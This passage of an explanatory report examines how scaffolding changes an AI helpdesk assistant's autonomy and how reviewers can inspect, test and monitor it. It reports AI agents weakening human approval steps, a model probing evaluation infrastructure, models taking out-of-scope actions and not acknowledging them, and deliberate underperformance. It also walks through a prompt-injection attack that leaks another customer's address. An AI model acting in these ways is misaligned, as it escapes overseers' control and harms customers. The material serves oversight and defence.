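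Inspecting code takes few resources, carries no risk of the system doing damage during the assessment, and works on a design that hasn't been deployed. A reviewer can repeat it for every release. But it can't reveal behaviour that appears only in use, how people respond to the system, or the effects of outside services. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, a service agent's conduct deteriorated after one generous refund. Its code hadn't changed, so an inspection would have given it the same grades before and after the refund.

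### What the pilot found

Three researchers graded ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on a level for each attribute. The applications were the five most popular projects that depended on AutoGen and five others that the researchers considered significant. Eight reached the highest level for actions, seven for environment, seven for human in the loop and three for orchestration. None reached it for observability, because all of them had logs or something better. GraphRAG-Ollama, which answers questions from a body of data, was the most constrained. Composio, a platform for building other applications, consistently overrode AutoGen's default of running code in a container.

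The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share that would agree if the raters had distributed the same ratings at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all attributes, κ was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement.

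| Attribute | κ |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The κ of 0.30 for actions is worrying, because reviewers want to know first what a system can do. But it may exaggerate the disagreement. When nearly all ratings fall in one category, chance agreement is high and each difference lowers κ sharply. If the individual ratings split like the final ones, with 80% at the highest level and 20% at the middle, chance agreement (P<sub>e</sub>) is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A κ of 0.30 would then mean that about 78% of pairs agreed. With only ten applications, a few differences could also change κ considerably.

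Developers can write their own tools or use another framework alongside AutoGen, and AutoGen's settings don't show what those additions do. A reviewer who wants a reliable entry for actions has to read the code of those tools, which takes much longer than searching for a setting.

### Inspection on a larger scale

Cihon and colleagues planned to grade every open-source AutoGen application with help from AI models, and to compare the grades with tests of running systems. Nobody appears to have published either study. The method also depends on the names and defaults of one framework, so each new framework needs its own list of settings.

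The closest later work is broader but manual. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected the code, configuration, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub. For each project, they recorded how a model's output could lead to an action, the safeguards along the way, the tests, and how ordinary features could combine to create risk. They did not grade the projects' autonomy.

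Researchers found several routes to similar powers in 152 projects, so a control on one route might not cover another. The helpdesk assistant could have the same problem. Suppose its mail tool requires a person to click to approve each reply, but the assistant can also add public comments to a ticket without approval, and the ticket software emails those comments to the customer. An inventory that lists "sends replies, after approval" would describe the mail tool correctly but miss the emails sent through ticket comments.

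Reviewers can easily miss the entries for two other patterns. In 127 projects, plugins or outside tool servers could extend what the model could call. In 123, an action that the software checked in interactive use might also be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one, or through an interface meant for other programs.

Of the 152 projects with overlapping routes, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, 106 had isolation such as a container, and 101 had explicit permission rules. Most projects had ordinary software tests, but only eight of the 157 tested for hostile instructions or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues checked whether safeguards were present, not whether they worked, and they describe the risky combinations as candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The counts are high partly because the study included only projects that let a model trigger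 some kind of action. Even so, they suggest that a reviewer who finds an approval function in the code still has to trace every route that should pass through it.

### Scoring the helpdesk assistant

Cihon and colleagues keep the five grades separate. For illustration, we add them up, counting lower, middle and higher as 0, 1 and 2, to get a score from 0 to 10. The helpdesk assistant isn't an AutoGen application, so we base the grades below on the definitions of the levels instead of on AutoGen settings. We assume that the assistant always runs in a restricted environment, that staff can look up any run in the ticket software, and that the refunds assistant also has a limit on its steps.

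| Change | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 0: summaries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: customer accounts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: notes file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: loop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5: replies after a click | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6: routine replies without a click | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
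| 7: automatic start, weekly sample | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 8: delegation to the refunds assistant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The largest increase comes at change 4, because the order of steps is no longer fixed and staff see only the outcome.

Several more consequential changes don't change the score. The notes file doesn't count because none of the attributes covers memory between sessions. The tools for sending replies and passing tasks to the refunds assistant don't count either, because both are preconfigured and the assistant had already reached that level when it got search. Change 6 makes no difference because a system that asks for approval of some replies and not others is still a mixture.

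Counted the same way, the ten applications in the pilot score between 2 and 8, and all except GraphRAG-Ollama score at least 6. An assistant that pays refunds at night without supervision therefore scores lower than nine of the ten, mainly because most of those nine can run arbitrary code outside a container. The scale is better at separating open-ended coding platforms from narrow products than at showing what a narrow product gains from added software. Cihon and colleagues recognise that an application's impact also depends on how it is used, and describe their attributes as practical rather than exhaustive.

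A reviewer can fill part of this gap with what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. Up to change 5, the worst the helpdesk assistant can do alone is mislead an employee or leave a bad note for a later session. After change 6, it can send a customer false or private information. After change 8, it can cause a payment as large as the refunds assistant allows. Changes 6 and 8 stand out on this measure but change 4 does not, so a reviewer would want to record the measure alongside the five grades. Whether an increase in the measure or the grades should lead to a new approval is a separate decision.

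### Checking combinations

Features that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together, and neither a list of tools nor a score shows when this is the case. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that an attacker can combine to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the text it processes.

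An attack on the helpdesk assistant after change 6 could go as follows.

1. Somebody writes a ticket about a late parcel and adds an instruction to look up another customer and include that person's address in the reply.
2. An employee starts a run, and the scaffolding passes the whole ticket to the model as input.
3. The model treats the added sentence as part of the job and requests the other customer's account.
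4. The lookup tool returns it, and the model writes a polite reply containing the address.
5. The assistant classes the reply as routine and sends it.

Every tool has worked as its developers intended. External communication includes email, requests to web addresses, images that load from them, and links for the user to click, since all of these can carry data out. If change 1 had let the assistant search the whole web instead of the company's help articles, the assistant could have put account details into a search query, and all three features would have been present by change 2. A single connection can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues that anyone had posted, open private code repositories, and publish text through proposed code changes.

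When Willison wrote this in June 2025, there was a very good chance that a model would follow such an instruction. In the 2026 tests of Claude models, attacks of this kind nearly always failed, even with permission checks off. But an attacker can keep sending tickets. If each attempt succeeded independently at the 0.09% average from those tests, 1,000 tickets would give

1 − (1 − 0.0009)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.59

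or a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company would probably notice a thousand strange tickets, so this is only a rough indication of why a low rate doesn't settle the matter.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops the trifecta into a design rule. It applies until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, and concerns three properties:

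- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session. If it needs all three, it should not operate autonomously, and a person must approve its actions or some other reliable check must validate them. Property C is broader than in Willison's version because it also includes changes, such as a payment, which can do harm even if no data leaves the company.

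The helpdesk assistant has property A from release 0, since customers write the tickets. It gains B at change 2, when it can read accounts. The notes file at change 3 lets it change only its own records, so it doesn't gain C until change 5, which adds replies. It then has all three properties, but change 5 also includes the check that the rule requires, because an employee has to click before anything is sent.

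Change 6 starts to remove that check. The assistant decides which replies are routine after it reads the customer's text, so a ticket that manipulates the reply may also manipulate the classification. Change 7 removes the remaining clicks. The weekly sample doesn't replace them, because an employee who finds a stolen address on Friday can't recall it. By change 8, property C includes payments. A reviewer using this rule would therefore object at change 6, where the autonomy score stays at 3.

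The team might be able to keep change 6. In Meta's example, an email assistant that reads a user's inbox becomes acceptable if it handles mail only from trusted senders, has no access to sensitive data, or sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A helpdesk can't choose its customers, but it could restrict each run to the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, as long as ordinary code enforces the restriction rather than an instruction to the model. The example attack would then fail at step 4. The assistant would technically still have property B, but an attacker could obtain only data about the account they wrote from.

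The rule also depends on each new session starting clean. If the assistant copies part of a hostile ticket into its notes file, it will read that text again in later sessions, even when every other input is trustworthy. A reviewer who applies the rule session by session should therefore count notes as untrusted if the assistant had read untrusted text in any session in which it wrote them. The reviewer should likewise assess an assistant together with any others it delegates to. If one assistant reads the tickets and accounts while another sends the mail, only the two together have all three properties.

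The rule is a check for prompt injection, and it is easier to apply than the autonomy grades because each answer is yes or no. However, it doesn't identify agents. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, including some in production, with as little human intervention as possible. This agent satisfies the rule because it processes only trusted data. Meta also states that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against mistakes or excessive privileges.

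## Testing the assembled system

Somebody has to run the assembled system to find out how it behaves, because an inventory only lists what the helpdesk assistant could do. For example, when a customer is angry and the refunds service is out of order, the assistant might leave the case for an employee, or it might look for another way to refund the customer.

The model's supplier has usually run tests already, but on a different system. A typical safety test sends the model a question and grades the answer. In the notation S = (M, H, E), the result covers M with the scaffolding and environment the supplier chose, which didn't include this company's mail tool, notes file or refunds assistant. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that every benchmark score depends on both the model and the software that builds its input, parses its requests and controls when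 it stops, although scores are usually published with only the model named.

A reviewer could still rely on the supplier's results if scaffolding had little effect on them. Researchers have measured that effect many times, and their findings vary a good deal.

### How much scaffolding changes what a model can do

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolding and choosing among several answers. For each technique, they made an early estimate of how much more computing power the original training would have needed to bring the same improvement. Most techniques matched the effect of a more than fivefold increase, and some a more than twentyfold increase, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost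 less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from a review, not from new experiments. They also don't isolate the effect of scaffolding, because some of the techniques alter the model itself.

Later comparisons keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the best available scaffolding with a simple loop on SWE-bench's software problems. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised average success by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI could not determine whether scaffolding had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

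*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that required getting a research paper's code running and reporting a result. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of them with scaffolding called CORE-Agent and 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with CORE-Agent, solving every task. Results differed partly because the scaffolding changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read answers off images of charts in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. Across the models, when an agent gave up on the paper's code and read a chart instead, its reading was right only about half the time.

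In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web searches and reading files. At the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffolding changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on scaffolding, but the results did not support this. One kind of scaffolding also had different tools, which may account for some of the gap.

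The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex CLI with a plain command line on harder software problems. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored higher with Codex CLI than the full version did with the plain command line.

Some comparisons found that changing the scaffolding made little difference to a model's performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares models' time horizons in those two products and in METR's own general-purpose scaffolding. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffolding with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so with GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise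 reports that pass rates for the same model stayed within 8 points across three kinds of scaffolding, but the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used for each solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

| Tasks | Model | Lowest result | Highest result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research code | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | Nadgir and colleagues |
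| Reproducing research code | Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% (command line) | 54.7% (Codex CLI) | Center for AI Safety |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% (command line) | 52.1% (Codex CLI) | Center for AI Safety |
| Time horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 | No significant difference | No significant difference | METR |

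METR compared one complete agent loop with another. A reviewer checking whether added software has turned a system into an agent usually has to compare the system with and without a component, where the difference can be much larger. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had GPT-5.2 translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Without tools, 19.75% of its translations were faithful. When it could compile each draft, read the error messages and try again, the figure rose to 61.25%. METR's result is therefore a poor reason to assume that adding a first loop to a product will make little difference.

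Adding software doesn't always raise the score, however. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, found that three kinds of scaffolding all lowered the scores of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five sets of questions. On 198 science questions, the model with each kind of scaffolding solved 8 to 13 that it had missed alone, but missed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly alone. A reviewer who looked only at the total would conclude that the system had become less capable and overlook the new successes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that scaffolding can strongly affect which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Reviewers therefore need to compare two versions of a product task by task.

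### Safety results and *Boiling the Frog*

Scaffolding can change safety scores as well. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and with three kinds of scaffolding, and scored 60,112 answers. Two kinds lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several calls and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so those calls were answering a different question.

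The average also hid opposite changes. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold worsened Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4's by 18.8. A reviewer therefore can't just subtract a standard allowance for scaffolding from the supplier's figure. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. But these benchmarks consist of questions, so even the scaffolded results are weak evidence of what a system would do with a mail tool.

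Bisconti and colleagues designed *Boiling the Frog* to test an agent's actions. Each of its 157 chains is a series of requests from a simulated office worker to an agent that can list, read and write files in an isolated folder. The early requests are ordinary edits. In most chains, carrying out a later request would put a file into a state the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe, such as a release policy that no longer requires a person's approval. Another 22 chains contain only legitimate requests, which help identify agents that seem safe because they do nothing. A separate model compares the file before and after the scored request without access to the agent's reply, so a cautious answer earns no credit if the agent made the change anyway.

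Across nine models, 44.4% of 1,403 judged cases ended in the unsafe state. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The rate across all nine models was 93.3% in chains about loss of control, where the risky edit typically weakened an approval step or other human oversight. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that models may not recognise such edits as a safety matter because the edits resemble routine paperwork. The helpdesk assistant could have this problem if it could edit the file that defines a routine reply. One polite request might then lead it to remove its own approval step.

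The researchers also ran some of the models with other scaffolding. GPT-5.3 Codex produced the unsafe state in 23.1% of cases with the original scaffolding but only 3.8% with Codex. That looks like a large improvement until one checks whether the agent was still working. For this purpose, the researchers calculate a "safe agency score":

SAS = B × max(C − U, 0)

B is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes correctly, C is the share of ordinary requests in which it changes a file, and U is the share of risky requests in which it produces the unsafe state. An agent that never edits anything scores zero, as does one that makes every edit requested. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 68.5% to 0.6% because with Codex it rarely made even the legitimate changes. Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate rose slightly with Claude Code, from 20.5% to 24.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed above 90% with every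 kind of scaffolding tested.

The benchmark offers some evidence that gradual requests make an agent less cautious. Unsafe results were most frequent when the risky request came between the third and tenth turns, and less frequent when it came first. But early and late risky requests belonged to different scenarios, so the content of the request may explain the difference. A cleaner test would compare results for the same request with and without the harmless requests before it. Each model also went through each chain only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

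Within a chain in *Boiling the Frog*, the requests become riskier while the model, tools and permissions stay the same. The paper therefore doesn't test gradual engineering changes like those at the helpdesk, where the software changes while customers keep writing about parcels and double charges.

### A procedure for detecting a crossing

A reviewer can reverse that design by keeping the requests fixed and changing the system. For the helpdesk assistant, this requires a test copy with invented customers, a mail server that delivers nothing and a payment system that records refunds without paying them. The copy must include the refunds assistant, or the test will miss the most consequential action. If release 0 is the approved baseline, the procedure is as follows.

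1. Run the baseline and the current version on the same tickets.
2. Remove one component at a time from the current version and run the tickets again.
3. Let the system run for longer with nobody present.
4. Change the goal, or block the usual way of reaching it.
5. Record every action that nobody requested.

A reviewer can't detect a crossing in step 1 from success rates alone, because if an employee promptly approves every draft, the assistant resolves the same tickets before change 6 as after it. The reviewer should therefore vary what people do. In the first set of runs, a tester starts the assistant and approves every draft. In the second, the tester starts it but approves nothing, so any reply that still reaches a customer went out without approval. In the third, the tickets arrive and nobody does anything. Release 0 would then leave the double-charge ticket untouched, while the current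 version would refund the customer. Running the intermediate releases as well would show that change 6 removed human control over routine replies and change 7 removed it over starting a run. If the company has also replaced the model since the approval, the reviewer needs another set of runs with the old software and the new model, to separate the effect of the software from that of the model.

Step 2 is an ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as removing one component and repeating the evaluation with everything else held fixed. If the prompt or token budget also changes, the difference in scores no longer isolates the component's effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffolding, test environments and token limits together in February 2026. That increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

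Even careful removal tests can be misleading, because components may have overlapping functions. Zhang and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three tools: the compiler, a search for definitions and a specialised translation model. Search added 12.4 points without the compiler but only 1.2 with it, since the compiler's error messages supplied much of the same information. Removing only search from the full system would therefore make it seem unimportant.

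Removing a tool can also improve results. Zhou and colleagues gave the model Kimi-K2.6 thirty competition problems and four attempts at each. After they removed the tools and the related instructions, correct attempts rose from 104 to 116, although the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. Removing a tool usually also removes text from the model's input, so the experiment changes two things at once.

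The length of the run matters in step 3 because some abilities appear only late. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its set of short cybersecurity exercises were solved only when an agent could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one larger exercise, estimated to take an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. The helpdesk assistant's cap of ten tool calls seems to rule out such long runs, but its notes file lets one run continue the work of another. The reviewer should therefore simulate several weeks of tickets, with the notes carried over, instead of testing each ticket from a clean start. A short test would have missed the late change in the service agent that Shao and colleagues studied.

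Step 4 checks whether the system is following a routine or choosing steps to reach a goal, which the formal measures of goal-directedness test more rigorously. For example, the tester could instruct the assistant to gather information and leave every ticket open. If it still closes tickets, it is following a routine that the instruction doesn't override. The tester could also make the refunds assistant return an error. A system that stays within its role would report the problem to staff. One with more freedom than intended might promise the customer a refund in a public comment or ask another service to issue a credit.

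AISI accidentally ran such a test when a set-up mistake made a cybersecurity task impossible and the model kept trying. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it is a good reason to isolate the test copy from live systems before blocking anything.

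The reviewer has to write down what each ticket authorises before recording unrequested actions in step 5. A question about a delivery date authorises a lookup and a reply, so a refund would count as unrequested even if the customer welcomed it. The reviewer should identify these actions from the scaffolding's logs and by comparing the databases before and after the test, rather than by asking the model. Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes took actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge these actions, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

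Nobody can read thousands of logs closely. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project used a language model to search them for specified behaviours, and found that one agent's scaffolding had leaked test data. But such a search finds only what somebody thought to specify. AISI treats the counts from its own automated monitor as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

### What the tests cost

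One run of each version isn't enough. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffolding moved GPT-4o's success rate in simulated retail customer service by 27 percentage points, but that was four tasks out of 15 and not statistically significant. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) also ran each version once when testing the effect of removing components. Without a step in which it checks the situation before acting, the agent completed three fewer tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that scores for the same model on the public SWE-bench leaderboard differed by a median of 15.6 points across scaffolding. In five cases where someone had resubmitted the same model with the same scaffolding, the median difference was still 5.4 points.

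Rare behaviour needs many more runs. If it occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer needs

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, 299 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tickets should vary, because repeating one ticket 299 times would reveal little about how the system handles others. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs.

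Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the notes file, the loop, the automatic start or delegation is responsible. Testing every combination of these four components takes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 configurations, or 4,784 runs at 299 runs per configuration. Testing the full system and then removing one component at a time takes only five configurations, or 1,495 runs.

The smaller design, which removes one component at a time, can miss interactions. Suppose the assistant sometimes keeps pressing a customer for information that nobody needs. Without the loop, it could still do so across several runs, because each answer from the customer starts a new run. Without the automatic start, it could send several messages within a single run. Neither removal would stop the behaviour, so the reviewer might wrongly clear both components. Testing one more configuration, with both removed, would reveal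 the connection and bring the total to 1,794 runs. An inventory helps because it shows which components could substitute for each other.

The cost of testing depends mainly on the length of a run. At 20 cents each, all 4,784 runs cost less than $1,000, so a company with short tickets might as well test every configuration. At $50 each, they cost $239,200, and even the five-configuration design costs $74,750. A reviewer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade longer runs against more runs. Stopping as soon as the behaviour appears saves money, and at a rate of 1% this takes 100 runs on average. If the behaviour never appears, the reviewer needs all 299 runs to rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence. AISI's open-source tool optstop stops an evaluation when the estimates are precise or stable enough.

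Even after those 299 clean runs, a helpdesk with 1,000 tickets a week could have several incidents a week, because the true rate could be just under 1%. Finding behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, with the same confidence, would take 29,956 runs of each configuration. Comparing two versions is also harder than seeing a behaviour once. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 3% takes more than 700 runs of each version.

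### When a clean result misleads

A system may pass a test because the testers didn't do enough to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation and includes improving the prompts, tools and scaffolding. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. A small token budget can also hide what a system can do. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

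Faults in the test can also make a system look harmless. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. A reviewer can guard against such errors by including ordinary tickets that the assistant is known to handle well. If it fails those, the absence of unwanted refunds is little evidence that the system is harmless. For the same reason, Bisconti and colleagues did not accept the low unsafe rate of GPT-5.3 Codex at face value.

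When a company tests its own product, the scaffolding is already fixed, and the main danger is testing a simplified copy. If the company leaves out the real notes file or sets a lower limit on tool calls, it is testing a weaker system than the one customers use. Customers may also write clearer, more detailed tickets than the testers did, which may elicit behavior that never appeared in testing.

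Test results can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when a prompt told them to, so a poor result doesn't prove a lack of ability. Models don't always recognise a test, though. In METR's automated runs, GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. How recognition changes behaviour is also hard to predict. A model that thinks the tickets are an exercise might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or might issue refunds freely because it believes no real money is involved.

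The reviewer can make the test harder to recognise by replaying old tickets, with realistic substitutes for personal details, and by removing giveaways such as customers called "Test User". The reviewer can also compare the results with how the assistant handles similar live tickets. If the assistant asks staff for help in 10% of test cases but only 1% of real ones, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour, whether or not the difference arises because it recognises the test.

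Even a realistic test covers only the system as it was that day. The supplier may replace the model, and a newer one won't necessarily behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The notes file will also gain entries that no tester has seen. The refunds team could raise its payment limit the day after the test without changing anything in the helpdesk team's software.

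## Monitoring the system in use

The helpdesk assistant can change after its last test, so the company has to measure what the assistant does each week and compare the figures with those from the last approval.

### Six measurements

Each measurement in the table can reveal rising autonomy, but each can also change for other reasons.

| Measurement | For the helpdesk assistant | What else could move it |
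|---|---|---|
| Length of unattended work | Minutes and tool calls between one human decision and the next | A faster or slower model, a slow database, harder tickets, several assistants sharing the work |
| Share of actions without approval | Replies and refunds that no employee approved, out of all replies and refunds | A different mix of tickets, such as more delivery questions before Christmas |
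| Runs no person started | Runs that a ticket, a schedule or another program started | More tickets, spam, automatic out-of-office replies |
| New combinations of tools | Pairs of tools that occur in one run but never did in the baseline period | A rare kind of ticket, a renamed tool, a baseline period that was too short |
| Depth of delegation | The longest chain of handoffs behind an action | A reorganisation that splits one assistant in two without adding permissions |
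| Irreversible actions | Emails sent and refunds paid per 100 tickets | A faulty product that many customers return |

The share of actions without approval depends heavily on what the company counts as an action. Suppose a typical run under change 5 consists of four lookups and one reply, and an employee approves the reply. One action in five then has approval. If the assistant starts making nine lookups per reply, only one in ten does, although staff control exactly as much as before. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents for chemistry, avoids this problem by counting only consequential decisions:

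R<sub>H</sub> = N<sub>gate</sub> / N<sub>decision</sub>

N<sub>gate</sub> is the number of points where a person must approve, and N<sub>decision</sub> is the number of consequential decisions. If the reply is the only consequential decision, R<sub>H</sub> is 1 in both cases. The company should list the consequential decisions in advance. Otherwise, the team could improve the figure by reclassifying some of them.

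Even an R<sub>H</sub> of 1 doesn't mean that anyone reads the replies. To check this, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. It also describes a test in which reviewers receive wrong but harmless proposals, which the software blocks from taking effect. If staff approve 200-word replies in two seconds, they probably aren't reading them. Few edits may just mean the drafts have improved, so the test with planted errors is better evidence.

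To count runs that no person started, the company has to log what triggered each run. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent records, calls the first step of each request "user-initiated" and the later ones "tool-initiated". The helpdesk would need another category for runs started by an event or a schedule. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an agent set up to start a session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes and then choose its own tasks without anyone requesting them. A preset policy limited the agent to inspection, reporting, writing tools and reversible maintenance, and ruled out payments.

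The helpdesk's log should also mark runs started by a reply to one of the assistant's own messages. If these runs increase while the number of new enquiries stays the same, the assistant is generating more of its own work.

Combinations of tools are easy to track in a small system. The assistant's five tools (search, account lookup, notes, replies and handoffs) form ten pairs, and the reviewer records which pairs occur during the baseline period. If account lookup and a handoff never occurred together in that period, the first run that combines them stands out. Once all ten pairs have occurred, the reviewer has to look at longer sequences instead.

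### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied several of these measurements to millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the public interface that customers' software uses to call Claude models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could examine only individual tool calls on the public interface.

For Claude Code, the researchers measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

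The median didn't reflect this change because it depends only on the middle turn, so the longest turns can double without moving it. The product was also growing quickly, and new users tend to give the agent less freedom, which would have offset any lengthening of turns among established users. A helpdesk with 1,000 runs a week can't rely on the 99.9th percentile, which would depend on one or two runs. It could track the 95th percentile instead and have somebody read the ten longest runs.

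The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that the time should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that experienced users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. This is plausible, though a seven-day average and gradual adoption of each new model would also smooth out jumps. If Anthropic is right, a company that reviews its system only when the model changes will miss some of the growth in autonomy.

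From mid-January, the longest times fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The fall therefore doesn't show that any particular user gave the agent less freedom. A company can partly account for such changes by following the same employees or the same types of ticket over time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

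The figures fit that account but don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and may have been readier to skip approvals from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Not every interruption is oversight, either. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but 17% came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Repeating the measurement today would also give a different result because Anthropic has changed the default so that most new sessions start without manual approval.

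Fewer interventions can also mean that a system needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped on its own to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it.

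Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls on its public interface, using each call's context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

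The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, about 8,000 in the sample, so we can't tell from it what share of agents can do something irreversible. A coding agent that edits files 500 times has 500 chances of entering the sample, while an agent that looks up one order and pays one refund has two. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

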